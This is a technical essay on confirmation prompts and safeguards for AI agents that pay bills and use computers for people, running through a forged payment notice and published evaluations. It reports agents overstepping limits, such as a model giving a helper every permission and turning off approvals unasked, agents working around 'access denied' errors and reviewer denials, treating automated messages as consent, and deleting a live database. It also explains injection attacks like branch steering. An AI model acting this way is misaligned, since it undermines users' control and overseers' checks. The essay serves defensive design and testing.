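A user can approve a kind of action once, in advance. For example, the user could tell the agent to pay ten household bills each month, up to 200 dollars each. The application would check every payment against that rule and ask only about exceptions. If one company changes its account during the year and three bills exceed the limit, the user answers four questions instead of 120.

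"Pay the bill" is also a small advance permission, but it should not cover a new account just because a notice on the page says the company now uses it. Otherwise, whoever wrote the notice could choose who gets the 180 dollars.

The permission should consist of values that the application can compare with the pending payment: the account ending 2093, a limit of 200 dollars, one payment a month and an end date. The agent can then pay a bill that rises from 180 to 190 dollars without asking the user, but it must still ask before paying account 4471, even if the notice of the new account is genuine.

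Approving a plan leaves the same gap unless the plan names the account. If the account is named, the application can stop the agent when the payment no longer matches the plan.

Advance permissions also tend to grow. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" clicks and session-wide grants only widen what an agent may do, and that no product in their survey has a principled way to narrow it again. Having software write the rules doesn't solve this yet. The rules generated by AgentSpec, a system they cite, covered only 71% of the constraints needed.

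OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also covers dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, contains some evidence that permissions blur over time. In one test, a dot handled an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one. Its permissions often changed along the way without the user saying so. Moderate breaches of scope, such as carrying information from one task into another, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the breaches was severe.

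Dots did much better when the change was explicit, passing all 17 such cases in a separate test that altered permissions partway through a task. Having the application enforce an end date is therefore safer than expecting the agent to notice that an old permission no longer fits.

An agent can also grant permissions itself. When OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work, Astra set up a helper that ran every hour to fix failing tests. Without asking, Astra enabled every available action for the helper and turned off approval of individual actions. Any step that reduces future questions should need the user's approval.

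### Restricted environments

A sandbox lets an agent work freely inside fixed limits. A coding agent might be allowed to change files in one project folder and contact a short list of websites, while the operating system blocks everything else. The user doesn't need to approve each command inside those limits, because a bad one can do little damage. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

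That figure measures prompts, not accidents, and it comes from software work, which suits sandboxes unusually well. Most of a programmer's commands affect only the project folder, and a programmer who keeps earlier versions can restore the folder after a mistake.

Sandboxing works much less well for a browser signed in to the user's accounts, because paying a bill changes something outside the computer. The sandbox has to let the agent contact the bank and use the signed-in session that authorizes payments. It therefore allows a payment to account 2093 and a payment to account 4471 alike. Running the browser on a remote computer protects the files on the user's laptop, but not the money in their bank account.

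Designers can still use parts of the idea. An agent comparing prices can use a browser that isn't signed in to anything, where few clicks need approval. For bills, the user could open a separate account holding only $300, or a bank might offer a login that can prepare payments but not release them. The user would then release ten payments together once a month, with any new payees listed first.

The new risk is that a limit may be set in the wrong place, because the agent doesn't ask anyone about actions within it. Wang and colleagues give the example of Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database in July 2025. They attribute the deletion to a sandbox configuration that let the agent write to live systems during a development task.

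Limits also need technical enforcement, because agents sometimes look for ways around them, and an instruction to keep out is much weaker than a block on access. OpenAI tested how its models react when the environment refuses them something, for example with an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without its other safeguards.

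### Automatic reviewers

Agents will still sometimes ask to go beyond the sandbox's limits, and a model can answer many of these requests in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to the Codex feature of that name, explains that the main agent keeps the same limits on files and network access, and a separate agent decides whether it may cross one when it needs to. According to OpenAI, this reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact of the action.

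OpenAI says Codex stops to ask a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. The reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, and after a rejection Codex often finds a safer way to continue. The 99% rate is hard to interpret for the same reason as the 97% rate among Claude Code's users.

Anthropic's automatic mode for Claude Code also has a model examine actions before they run. Anthropic designed this reviewer to read the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the results that tools return, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. In December 2025, Google announced a similar check for Chrome's agent, called the User Alignment Critic. A separate model, which sees a description of each proposed action but no raw page content, compares the action with the user's goal and can veto it. After repeated vetoes, the agent can return control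 to the user.

Keeping the page away from the reviewer prevents an attacker from using it to influence the reviewer's decision, but it also removes evidence. At the water company's site, the reviewer would receive only a request to pay the water bill and a proposed payment of 180 dollars, which matches the request. It would have no grounds to reject the payment without the payment history, which shows that the account is new.

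#### What OpenAI measured

Saving prompts is worthwhile only if the reviewer stops most of what a careful user would have stopped. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reports results on an internal benchmark of computer-use tasks, which it selected adversarially to elicit misbehaviour. In the system card, it reports a similar comparison for a different safeguard, the confirmation policy. The percentages are rates of bad outcomes:

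| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post, without Auto-review | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Launch post, with Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| System card, without confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| System card, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The tasks in the system card are set in realistic applications for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. Ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions can lead the agent into mistakes, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised payment, but every task can be completed safely. The launch post's benchmark appears to be closely related. Neither description mentions planted instructions, so the results are only weak evidence about forged notices.

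Auto-review removed about four-fifths of Sol's bad outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's. Astra may already avoid the obvious mistakes, leaving those that a second model also has trouble detecting. Chance could also explain the result, because a difference of 0.6 percentage points may come down to a handful of tasks, and the post doesn't give the total. It also doesn't report how many legitimate actions the reviewer blocked.

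The choice of model mattered more than Auto-review, since Astra did better without it than Sol did with it. But the 2.4% is not an estimate of the rate in a product, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult tasks and ran the comparison in a simplified research setup that users never see.

#### After the reviewer refuses

A reviewer's refusal is useful only if the agent accepts it. OpenAI tested this by starting each run just after Auto-review had denied a request and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs at maximum effort, mostly by retrying nearly the same command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps that OpenAI had deliberately left in the reviewer's configuration. Astra never tried to get around the denial. OpenAI built this test after finishing Astra's training, so the test can't have been part of that training.

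An agent may also mistake an automated reply for the user's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it could attack targets outside its assignment. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after recognising in its reasoning that they were automated. The exercises differed greatly from ordinary browsing, and Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. Still, an application with an automatic reviewer should record who approved an action, and should never accept the reviewer's approval where the policy requires the user's.

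### Tracking where data came from

Kolluri and colleagues have software check which data influenced an action, whereas an automatic reviewer judges whether the action looks right. The software asks the user only when untrusted data could have affected something consequential.

Every piece of data carries a label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and lists the people who may read it. The user's request is trusted, while an email from a stranger is not. When the agent combines data, the software works out the new label by fixed rules. The result is untrusted if any input is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

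The model's context has a label too. Once the model reads a stranger's email, the software treats every later decision as possibly influenced by it. Before each consequential action, the software checks that both the context behind the decision and the important details, such as the recipient, are trusted. An action that sends data out can also pass if every recipient is allowed to read that data. If the check fails, the user has to approve the action.

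If applied naively, these rules would make nearly everything untrusted after the agent reads its first web page. An earlier system, Fides, therefore hides untrusted text in variables. The planning model receives a name such as "email_1" and can pass the contents to a tool without reading them. It can also have an isolated second model extract something from them. In Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, the planning model is also given the rules, has to explain why it needs to open a variable, and can ask the user to endorse the contents when it opens one.

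#### Results on two benchmarks

Kolluri and colleagues measure the burden on the user in two ways. The first is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks that the agent completes. The second, which they call TCR@k, is a completion rate with a limit on questions:

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals ÷ all tasks

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks that the agent finishes without asking anything. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, OpenAI's o3-mini model produced these results:

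| Agent | Total approvals | Tasks completed without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Adds labels and checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for Fides, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). Most users would probably accept that tradeoff.

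These figures also show that a protected agent completes more tasks than an unprotected one when both have to work without asking for approval. Such defences are often criticised for reducing the number of tasks an agent completes, by up to 30% in earlier studies. Kolluri and colleagues argue that those studies compared a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that would keep stopping for approval in a real product.

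The second benchmark, WASP, is closer to computer use. An agent operates imitations of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and has to post a comment or upvote a post while facing injected instructions meant to divert it. Across four models, the attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 29% of cases on GitLab and 36% to 61% on Reddit. The attacks never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. Prudentia completed more tasks than the ordinary agent in seven of the eight comparisons and as many in the eighth.

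WASP is an easy case for this method, though. Upvoting a post doesn't require reading it, so Prudentia could leave all the untrusted text hidden. Kolluri and colleagues also marked only the posts and issue descriptions as untrusted, and trusted the site's own buttons and text boxes. Their security results on AgentDojo assume that the user stops every action caused by an attack, which is optimistic given Anthropic's experiment.

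#### The labels on the water bill

In the water bill example, whether the agent asks the user depends heavily on how the data is labeled. Suppose the user's saved payees are labeled trusted and everything on the payment page is labeled untrusted. A payment to the saved account, 2093, then goes through without a question. A payment to 4471 fails the check because the number came from the page, so the agent asks the user. That question is worth asking, and no wording in the notice can prevent it.

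If the software trusts the water company's own page elements, as Kolluri and colleagues trusted Reddit's, it will trust them even after a thief has tampered with the page. It will label the thief's account number as trusted and send the payment without asking the user.

The agent has to read the page to find the bill, and if the software distrusts the whole page, it will treat every click after that as possibly influenced by it. The method therefore works best when the agent pays through a defined function, where the software can check the payee by itself. The labels also don't prevent ordinary mistakes, such as a model misreading $180 as $1,800. Kolluri and colleagues say their checks can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks.

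### Planning before the agent sees the screen

Untrusted text is hard to hide from an agent that works by looking at the screen. The same click can log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by having one model write the whole plan before anything on the screen can influence it.

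Computer tasks are more predictable than they look. A website may show a cookie banner, the browser may already be open, or a click may fail, and a good planner can prepare for each of these by writing the plan as a short program with branches. At each step, a perception model describes the current screen, and another isolated model checks the description against a condition the planner wrote earlier, such as "Am I on the login page?" An ordinary program then follows the branch for "yes" or "no". The perception model can supply a button's position, but it can't add a step to the plan.

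Such plans were long, averaging 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for a similar system on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, so an agent that normally completed 70 tasks out of 100 would complete at most about 40. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because planning in advance spares them decisions they handle badly. Foerster and colleagues also report how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. That measure is an upper bound, because a real user would need some way to tell which attempt had worked, and some tasks, such as paying a bill, can't safely be repeated.

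Foerster and colleagues didn't count approvals. In principle, a user could face far fewer of them, because they could approve the plan once and know that no web page can add to it. But few users would read 213 lines of code before paying a water bill, so most would have to rely on a summary.

An attacker can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one version, an advertisement contains a fake cookie pop-up. The plan includes dismissing any cookie pop-up, so when the perception model finds the fake one, the agent follows the plan, clicks it and opens the attacker's site. As a defence, the software can compare the screenshot with the page's underlying code, or use an independent model to check what the perception model found. Foerster and colleagues built attacks aimed at both defences, including tiny changes to an advertisement's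 pixels that make the perception model report a wrong but convincing position. They conclude that any defence against this kind of attack on a computer-use agent will be probabilistic.

In the water bill example, the outcome depends on what the planner wrote before seeing the notice. If the plan contains the instruction "if the page asks for a new payee, add it", the forged notice can get the payee added just by asking. The agent would check with the user if the instruction were instead "if the account doesn't end in 2093, stop and ask". The planner needs the old account number to write that check, which is one more reason to take the number from the user's records before the agent opens the page.

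### Whether the user or software should decide

Developers increasingly want users to decide only rare, high-stakes cases and software to handle the rest. One reason is evidence from experiments like Anthropic's, in which most people approved a plainly dangerous command. Another is that an agent that waits for a person every few minutes saves that person little work. Kolluri and colleagues add that a fixed check on data labels, unlike a person, isn't subject to lapses of attention.

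Wang and colleagues disagree. They accept that current approval prompts work badly, but argue that automatic judgment can't replace the user. Text that an attacker uses to mislead the agent may also mislead a second model that reads it. The second model also has to check each action against the user's request, and people write vague requests. Someone who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions has, on a literal reading, authorised whatever an attacker put in the file. Sometimes the information needed to decide is missing. They cite experiments in which letting agents ask clarifying questions raised task success by up to 74%.

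They also argued from industry practice. They found that, as of April 2026, none of 21 products used a model to check actions against the user's intent, and took this as a sign that developers had found such checks unreliable. That argument is much weaker now that Codex offers Auto-review and automatic review is the default in Claude Code and in the newer version of Claude in Chrome. Neither the earlier absence of these checks nor their wide adoption proves whether they are reliable.

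Their point about misleading pages applies most strongly to a reviewer that reads everything the agent reads. Anthropic and Google have weakened it by keeping page content away from the reviewer, although the agent still chooses the action that the reviewer sees. Their point about missing facts still applies to all of these designs and to data labels, because none of them supplies the missing fact.

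The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues also want software to filter out the clearly safe and clearly dangerous actions. They still disagree about whether a model can tell when it lacks a fact that only the user has. The reductions in user questions published by OpenAI and Anthropic don't settle this, since the number of questions also falls when a reviewer wrongly approves a doubtful payment.

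For payments, a designer can keep the fixed rule about new payees in the application without waiting for the answer, and let an automatic reviewer handle the clicks that lead up to the payment. The reviewer must be able to pass a case to the user as well as approve or block it. If it only blocks the payment to account 4471 and tells the agent to find a safer way, the agent may go back to the same page to look for one.

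## Testing whether the pauses prevent harm

A pause saves the water company's customer 180 dollars only if the agent asks before paying the thief and the customer then says no. OpenAI has published many figures on how often its agents ask, and some on how often they obey planted instructions. It has published much less on whether these pauses reduce users' losses of money or data, so designers have to combine the available figures and test for themselves what those figures don't cover.

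### How often agents ask when they should

Confirmation recall is how often an agent asks for confirmation when it should. OpenAI measured an average of 92% for Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to its o3 model four months later, it reran the test and got 94%. The new version asked before every financial transaction in the test.

Two percentage points is about a dozen tasks out of 607, so the improvement may be chance. The average can also hide a serious gap. If the 20 categories were the same size, Operator could have scored 92% by never asking in one and asking 97% of the time in the other 19. Each category would also have had only about 30 tasks, and an agent that asks before all 30 payments in a test could still fail to ask before nearly one in ten in the long run.

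Later results separate the most serious actions from the rest:

| Model | Date | General or overall | Payments | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | not reported | not reported |
| Operator on o3 | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | not reported |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
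| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The rows don't form a single trend, because the test changed. When OpenAI published ChatGPT agent's results, it listed the two Operator models at 90.8% and 92.1%, each a little lower than before. It also said ChatGPT agent's 91.0% was an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI introduced what it called an improved version of the test but didn't describe the improvements.

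Comparisons are safer among models tested on the new version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) both include older models for reference, and every general score from GPT-5.2 Thinking onwards is between 91% and 94%. The agents became much more capable over this period but no better at asking when they should. The remaining cases may be ambiguous, or the test's answer key may still contain errors.

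The misses are mostly outside payments and important messages, which is reassuring when the danger is an honest mistake. But at 98% on payments, Sol still makes one payment in 50 without asking. For a customer who makes 120 payments a year, all needing approval, that is two or three unapproved payments.

Recall could be much lower during an attack than in ordinary use, because an attacker can pick an action that the agent rarely asks about, or persuade the agent that the user has already approved it. OpenAI presented Operator's 607 tasks as a test of protection against the model's own mistakes, and none of the scores in the table is specifically for hostile pages.

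### What happens when the user says yes

Suppose an agent has followed an attacker's instructions and is about to take the harmful action. Let r be confirmation recall and a be the chance that the user approves a harmful request. The harm occurs if the agent doesn't ask, which has probability 1 − r, or if it asks and the user approves, which has probability r·a. The share of followed attacks that still cause harm is therefore:

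(1 − r) + r·a

With r = 0.94, the general score for GPT-5.5, and some illustrative values of a, the results are:

| Chance that the user approves a harmful request (a) | Share of followed attacks that still cause harm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.93 | 0.93 |

The last row uses the older approval rate for all Claude Code prompts, most of which were harmless, so it represents a user who approves harmful requests as often as any others. Anthropic's testers did only slightly better, approving a dangerous command 86% of the time, which would give 0.87.

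Designers can also use the formula to decide what to improve. If users approve half of harmful requests, raising recall from 0.94 to 1 lowers the harmful share only from 0.53 to 0.50. Keeping recall at 0.94 but getting users to approve only 40% lowers it to 0.44. Better recall matters more when users are careful. If they approve only 10% of harmful requests (a = 0.1), perfect recall would prevent about a third of the remaining harm.

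The formula assumes that *r* stays the same during an attack. If an injection lowers *r* to 0.6, even the careful user in the first row suffers harm in 46% of the attacks the agent follows. A misled agent may also write a misleading question, which raises *a*.

#### Operator's 90% claim

OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. It doesn't explain how it calculated this or how it counted cases where the user approved a mistake. The figure is close to the 92% recall, so OpenAI may have assumed that users would catch nearly every mistake the agent asked about.

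A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the agent asks and the user refuses. If the agent asks about a fraction r of its mistakes and users approve a fraction a of those, confirmations prevent r·(1 − a) of all mistakes. With r = 0.92, a 90% reduction requires users to approve no more than about 2% of the mistakes put to them. If they approve half, the reduction is 46%. If they approve 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, it is about 13%.

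The trial OpenAI used to find Operator's baseline mistakes can't settle the matter either, because it produced only 13 mistakes. Even if users had caught 12 of them, the sample would be too small to distinguish a 90% reduction from a 70% one. The claimed 90% reduction is best treated as an estimate of what confirmations could achieve with very attentive users.

#### Counting bad outcomes instead of questions

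The GPT-6 Astra system card offers better evidence, because OpenAI counted what went wrong with and without a confirmation policy. The last section gave the overall rates, but the effect differs greatly by type of harm:

| Bad outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
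| Unauthorised messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but little more than a third of its data leaks and unauthorised messages. For Astra, it made no useful difference to leaks. An agent usually has an obvious moment to ask before making a payment, but it can leak data by typing in the wrong box or sharing the wrong file.

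Sol's results also show why high recall isn't enough to prevent harm. Sol asked before 98% of payments in the recall test, yet 7.4% of its runs in the transactions category of the second test went wrong with the policy in place. Some of that gap arises because the second test's tasks are deliberately harder, but an agent can also ask properly and still pay the wrong person. OpenAI doesn't say what answers the agent received when it asked, so these results don't show how much the policy would help real users.

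### How often agents obey planted instructions

The harm formula starts from attacks that the agent has followed. A designer also needs to know how often the agent follows an attack, and especially how often it does so silently.

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. With no protection, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Adding only written instructions reduced this to 47%, and the finished model was susceptible in 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed the examples by hand and found one truly concerning case, which the injection monitor caught. The later o3 version was susceptible in 20%.

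These scenarios were harder than an average web page, since each had already succeeded against an earlier model. But OpenAI knew about all of them while it was improving Operator, so the 23% figure is weak evidence about new attacks and is now mainly of historical interest.

ChatGPT agent's results separate simple distractions from attempts to steal data. OpenAI based these tests of the visual browser on attacks that its testers had found, and reported how often each model resisted. The table turns those figures into failure rates:

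| Attack in the visual browser | Operator | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| Making the agent fetch data and then send it | 42% | 25% | 33% |

ChatGPT agent was the best of the three at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse than the o3 version of Operator at resisting data theft. A single average score would have hidden this difference. The tests covered the model alone, without its monitors, so fewer of these attacks should succeed in the finished product.

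For several later models, OpenAI published injection results that don't involve screens. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of attacks in connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email, and 97.8% of attacks in the results of function calls. Both tests came from the same data as its training, and OpenAI says they don't measure how well it handles new attacks. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on connectors, but this small drop is hard to interpret because GPT-5.1's score on the same test fell from 78.1% to 64.9% between the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 system cards.

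#### The latest results

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra failed to resist 0.21% of indirect injections from an automated attacker, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trains Astra against an automated attacker, so the model may do less well against people who try different attacks.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran 1,810 selected attacks across coding, tool use and computer use. It estimated that the chance of at least one of 15 attempts succeeding in a given scenario was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards enabled and 27.0% for Sol. Astra's published figure combines the three kinds of work, so the rate for computer use alone could be higher or lower.

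The 0.21% and 8.5% figures can both be true of the same model. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, and Gray Swan's attacks may also have been better. An attacker can usually make more than one attempt, and a forged notice that fools 0.21% of agents would fool about 21 if it reached 10,000.

Someone choosing among agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needs results from the same attacks, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards switched on.

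One of OpenAI's tests resembles the problem of on-screen guidance more closely. An agent was given a browsing task but no internet connection, and could find a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released after Astra, followed them in 11% of the runs in which it found the board. A developer who switches to a cheaper model should therefore repeat the injection tests.

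OpenAI also tested dots, its always-on agents, with hostile emails. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks. None of the roughly 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another test, an attacker with a copy of the confirmation policy kept revising a single email based on the dot's responses. It made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 chains of revisions, and none succeeded. In the runs OpenAI inspected, the dots commonly set suspicious requests aside and notified or asked the user.

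Attempts in the same chain resemble each other, so the number of chains is a safer sample size to use than the number of attempts. With no successes in 100 chains, the true success rate per chain could still be as high as 3%.

Human testers found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested some of the scenarios, where the changes worked even when the user had told the dot never to ask for permission. OpenAI says the remaining known attacks need a lot of preparation and are often hard to reproduce. Automated attacks can be run in enormous numbers, but these findings show why a test plan also needs people.

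#### What counts as a failure

A team that reuses these rates needs to know whether the test counted asking the user as resisting the attack. OpenAI counted Operator's question about the survey email as a mitigated injection, which suggests that it did. If so, the 23% already excludes attacks that led to a question, and using it in the harm formula would count the benefit of asking twice.

A better test records separately whether the agent ignored the instruction, told the user about it, asked whether to follow it, or obeyed silently. The designer can then apply the user's approval rate only to the attacks that led to a question.

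### When most alarms are false

OpenAI tested Operator's injection monitor on 77 injection attempts, and it caught all but one, a recall of 99%. The missed attempt was borderline, and Operator hadn't followed its instructions. The monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 90%. It wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 screens from normal use, or 0.34%.

These are good results for a single screen, but a task includes many screens. If each one has an independent 0.34% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a 50-screen task is:

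1 − (1 − 46/13,704)^50 ≈ 0.15

About 15% of harmless tasks would therefore stop unnecessarily. Real screens aren't independent, because a page that looks suspicious once will probably look suspicious again after the agent scrolls. If false alarms came in groups of five, only about 3% of tasks would have any, but the affected users would have to dismiss several in a row.

The 90% precision is even less informative about ordinary use, because OpenAI's test set contained far more attacks than people normally meet. Suppose one screen in 10,000 contains an attack, which is one attack in every 200 tasks of 50 screens. Over 10,000 screens, the monitor would raise about one correct alarm and 34 false ones, so about 3% of its alarms would be real.

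The same monitor can therefore be right in 90% of its alarms in a test and 3% in daily use. The share depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Screens containing an attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% |

The monitor may be well worth using even though it stops 34 harmless screens for every theft it catches. But if every alarm goes to the user, they learn from the false alarms to dismiss the next one.

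A second check could examine each alarm before the user sees it. Suppose, for illustration, that it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones. About 22% of the remaining alarms would then be real, and the user would see four or five alarms instead of 35. The second check should use different evidence, such as the payment history, because a similar model given the same screen is likely to make the same mistakes.

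The 99% recall figure covers attacks that OpenAI already knew about. Recall was only 79% when testers found the new attacks that prompted OpenAI's one-day update. A team should therefore also measure recall on attacks discovered after the monitor's last update, before using them to improve it.

### When a question is worth its cost

A designer can use the same quantities to decide whether the agent should ask at all. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p·L. If it asks, the user still approves some harmful actions, so the expected loss is p·a·L, plus c for the question. Asking is better when:

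p·L·(1 − a) > c

For the 180-dollar bill, suppose the user approves half of harmful requests and a question costs 20 cents, the value of 36 seconds at 20 dollars an hour. The agent should then ask when p is above 0.20 ÷ (180 × 0.5), or about 1 in 450. These inputs are illustrative, and a designer would have to measure them.

The forged notice easily passes this test because the chance of fraud in the running example is one in ten. An ordinary payment to the usual account fails it. If such a payment goes wrong once in 10,000 times, asking the user saves less than one cent on average and costs 20 cents.

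The threshold also depends on how often the user approves harmful requests. If the user approves only 10% of them, asking is worthwhile when more than 1 in 810 requests is harmful, but if the user approves 93%, the threshold rises to 1 in 63. A product with inattentive users should therefore ask fewer questions and rely more on limits that don't need an answer.

#### What the rule omits

The rule leaves out the harm from refusing genuine requests. Suppose the user wrongly refuses one genuine payment in ten, and each refusal leads to a 15-dollar late fee. The threshold then rises from 1 in 450 to about 1 in 54, so this omission matters far more than the exact cost of the user's time.

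It also compares asking with only one alternative, going ahead. In the first section's example, asking a user who guesses was better than obeying the notice but worse than paying the old account. The designer has to compare asking with the other safe options, including stopping with a report.

Each question may also make the user less attentive to later ones. Suppose that 119 routine questions a year raise the chance that the user approves a forged notice from 50% to 60%. With one changed account a year and a one-in-ten chance of fraud, this costs 1.80 dollars a year on average. That is 1.5 cents per routine question, a small addition to the 20 cents for the time spent answering. For a business with an 18,000-dollar payment in doubt, the same loss of attention would cost 1.50 dollars per question, far more than the time spent answering.

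Finally, the rule needs a value for p, and the agent may have based its estimate on a page designed to mislead it. The application should instead set p based on the type of action and facts such as whether the payee is new. Some losses, such as a leaked medical record, are also hard to express in dollars and may need a fixed rule instead of a calculation.

### Measuring needless questions

An agent can reach 100% confirmation recall by asking before every click. Evaluations therefore also need to report the share of harmless actions for which the agent asks for confirmation.

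The o3 version of OpenAI's Operator refused every task in two tests of harmful requests, up from 97%, while its rate of wrongly refusing acceptable ones fell from 30% to 13%. Together, these figures show that OpenAI didn't achieve the stricter refusals just by making the agent refuse more often. But OpenAI doesn't report a matching rate of unnecessary confirmation requests alongside its confirmation recall scores.

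The closest available measure is "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", a category OpenAI added to its checks on GPT-5.4. OpenAI took real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It lists the behaviour under deception because its earlier research had reported it that way for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The method has the advantage of using real requests, but the conversations represent ChatGPT use in general, so the result doesn't show how often an agent interrupts someone who is paying a bill.

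OpenAI used a more suitable design to test the automatic reviewer for dots. It replayed 5,000 unedited requests from its own staff's work to see how many the reviewer would deny. It also edited records of real work so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the words in which the user had permitted it, and made 30 such records for each of six threats. A team could test confirmations in the same way, checking that the agent goes ahead when the permission is there and asks when it is missing.

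Kolluri and colleagues measure completion rate with a limit on approvals, which also helps here because an agent can't improve its score by asking more often.

Whoever labels the test should count a question as needless if the user has already given specific permission, or if the action is harmless whatever the answer. A "yes" from the user does not by itself make a question needless, because a question about a genuine new account is worth asking even though the right answer is yes.

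Teams should report needless questions per task as well as per action, because a low rate per action can add up over a long task. An agent that asks needlessly before 2% of harmless actions will interrupt the user almost once per task, on average, if each task has 40 such actions.

### A test plan

A good test compares pages that differ in one respect, so that the team knows what caused a change in the agent's behaviour. For an agent that pays bills, the set could begin like this:

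| What the agent meets | What it should do | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The usual bill, with a standing permission to pay the old account | Pay without asking | Needless questions |
| A genuine notice of a new account | Ask before saving the payee | Missing confirmation |
| A forged notice with the same wording | Ask in the same way | A dependence on clues that attackers can remove |
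| The forged notice, plus a claim that the user has already approved it | Ask in the same way | An attacker can switch off the question |
| An email telling the agent to resign on the user's behalf | Refuse and tell the user | Silent compliance |

The genuine and forged notices should look identical but lead to different accounts in a simulated bank. The agent can't tell them apart, so to score well it has to ask the user in both cases. If it treats them differently, the two pages probably differ in a way the team missed.

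#### Testing the agent alone

The team should run every case many times, because the same agent may ask on one run and not on the next. If the agent never fails in 300 independent runs, its true failure rate is probably below 1%. Pages should vary in wording and layout, and some tasks should be long, with the hostile page near the end. OpenAI recommends making tests as long as real use and building them from past failures. It found that improving on such tests led to safer behaviour after deployment.

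Some of the attackers should be people who know the confirmation policy, because a determined criminal will eventually learn it. The team should keep some of the attacks these people devise out of training and use them only for measurement.

The pages also have to look real, because an agent that suspects a test may take more care to ask the user than it would when working for a customer. A fake bank called "Test Bank" would encourage that suspicion. When OpenAI simulated its staff's coding work, it found signs in Astra's reasoning that the model suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

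For each run, the team should record where the money or data went, whether the agent asked the user, and whether its question was accurate. An agent that asks about "the water company's new account" has asked in time, but its question is inaccurate because it treats the forged notice as real.

#### Testing with real users

The team needs human participants to measure a, the chance that the user approves a harmful request, because tests of the agent alone can't measure it. The participants must use the agent for ordinary tasks and not know when an attack will come.

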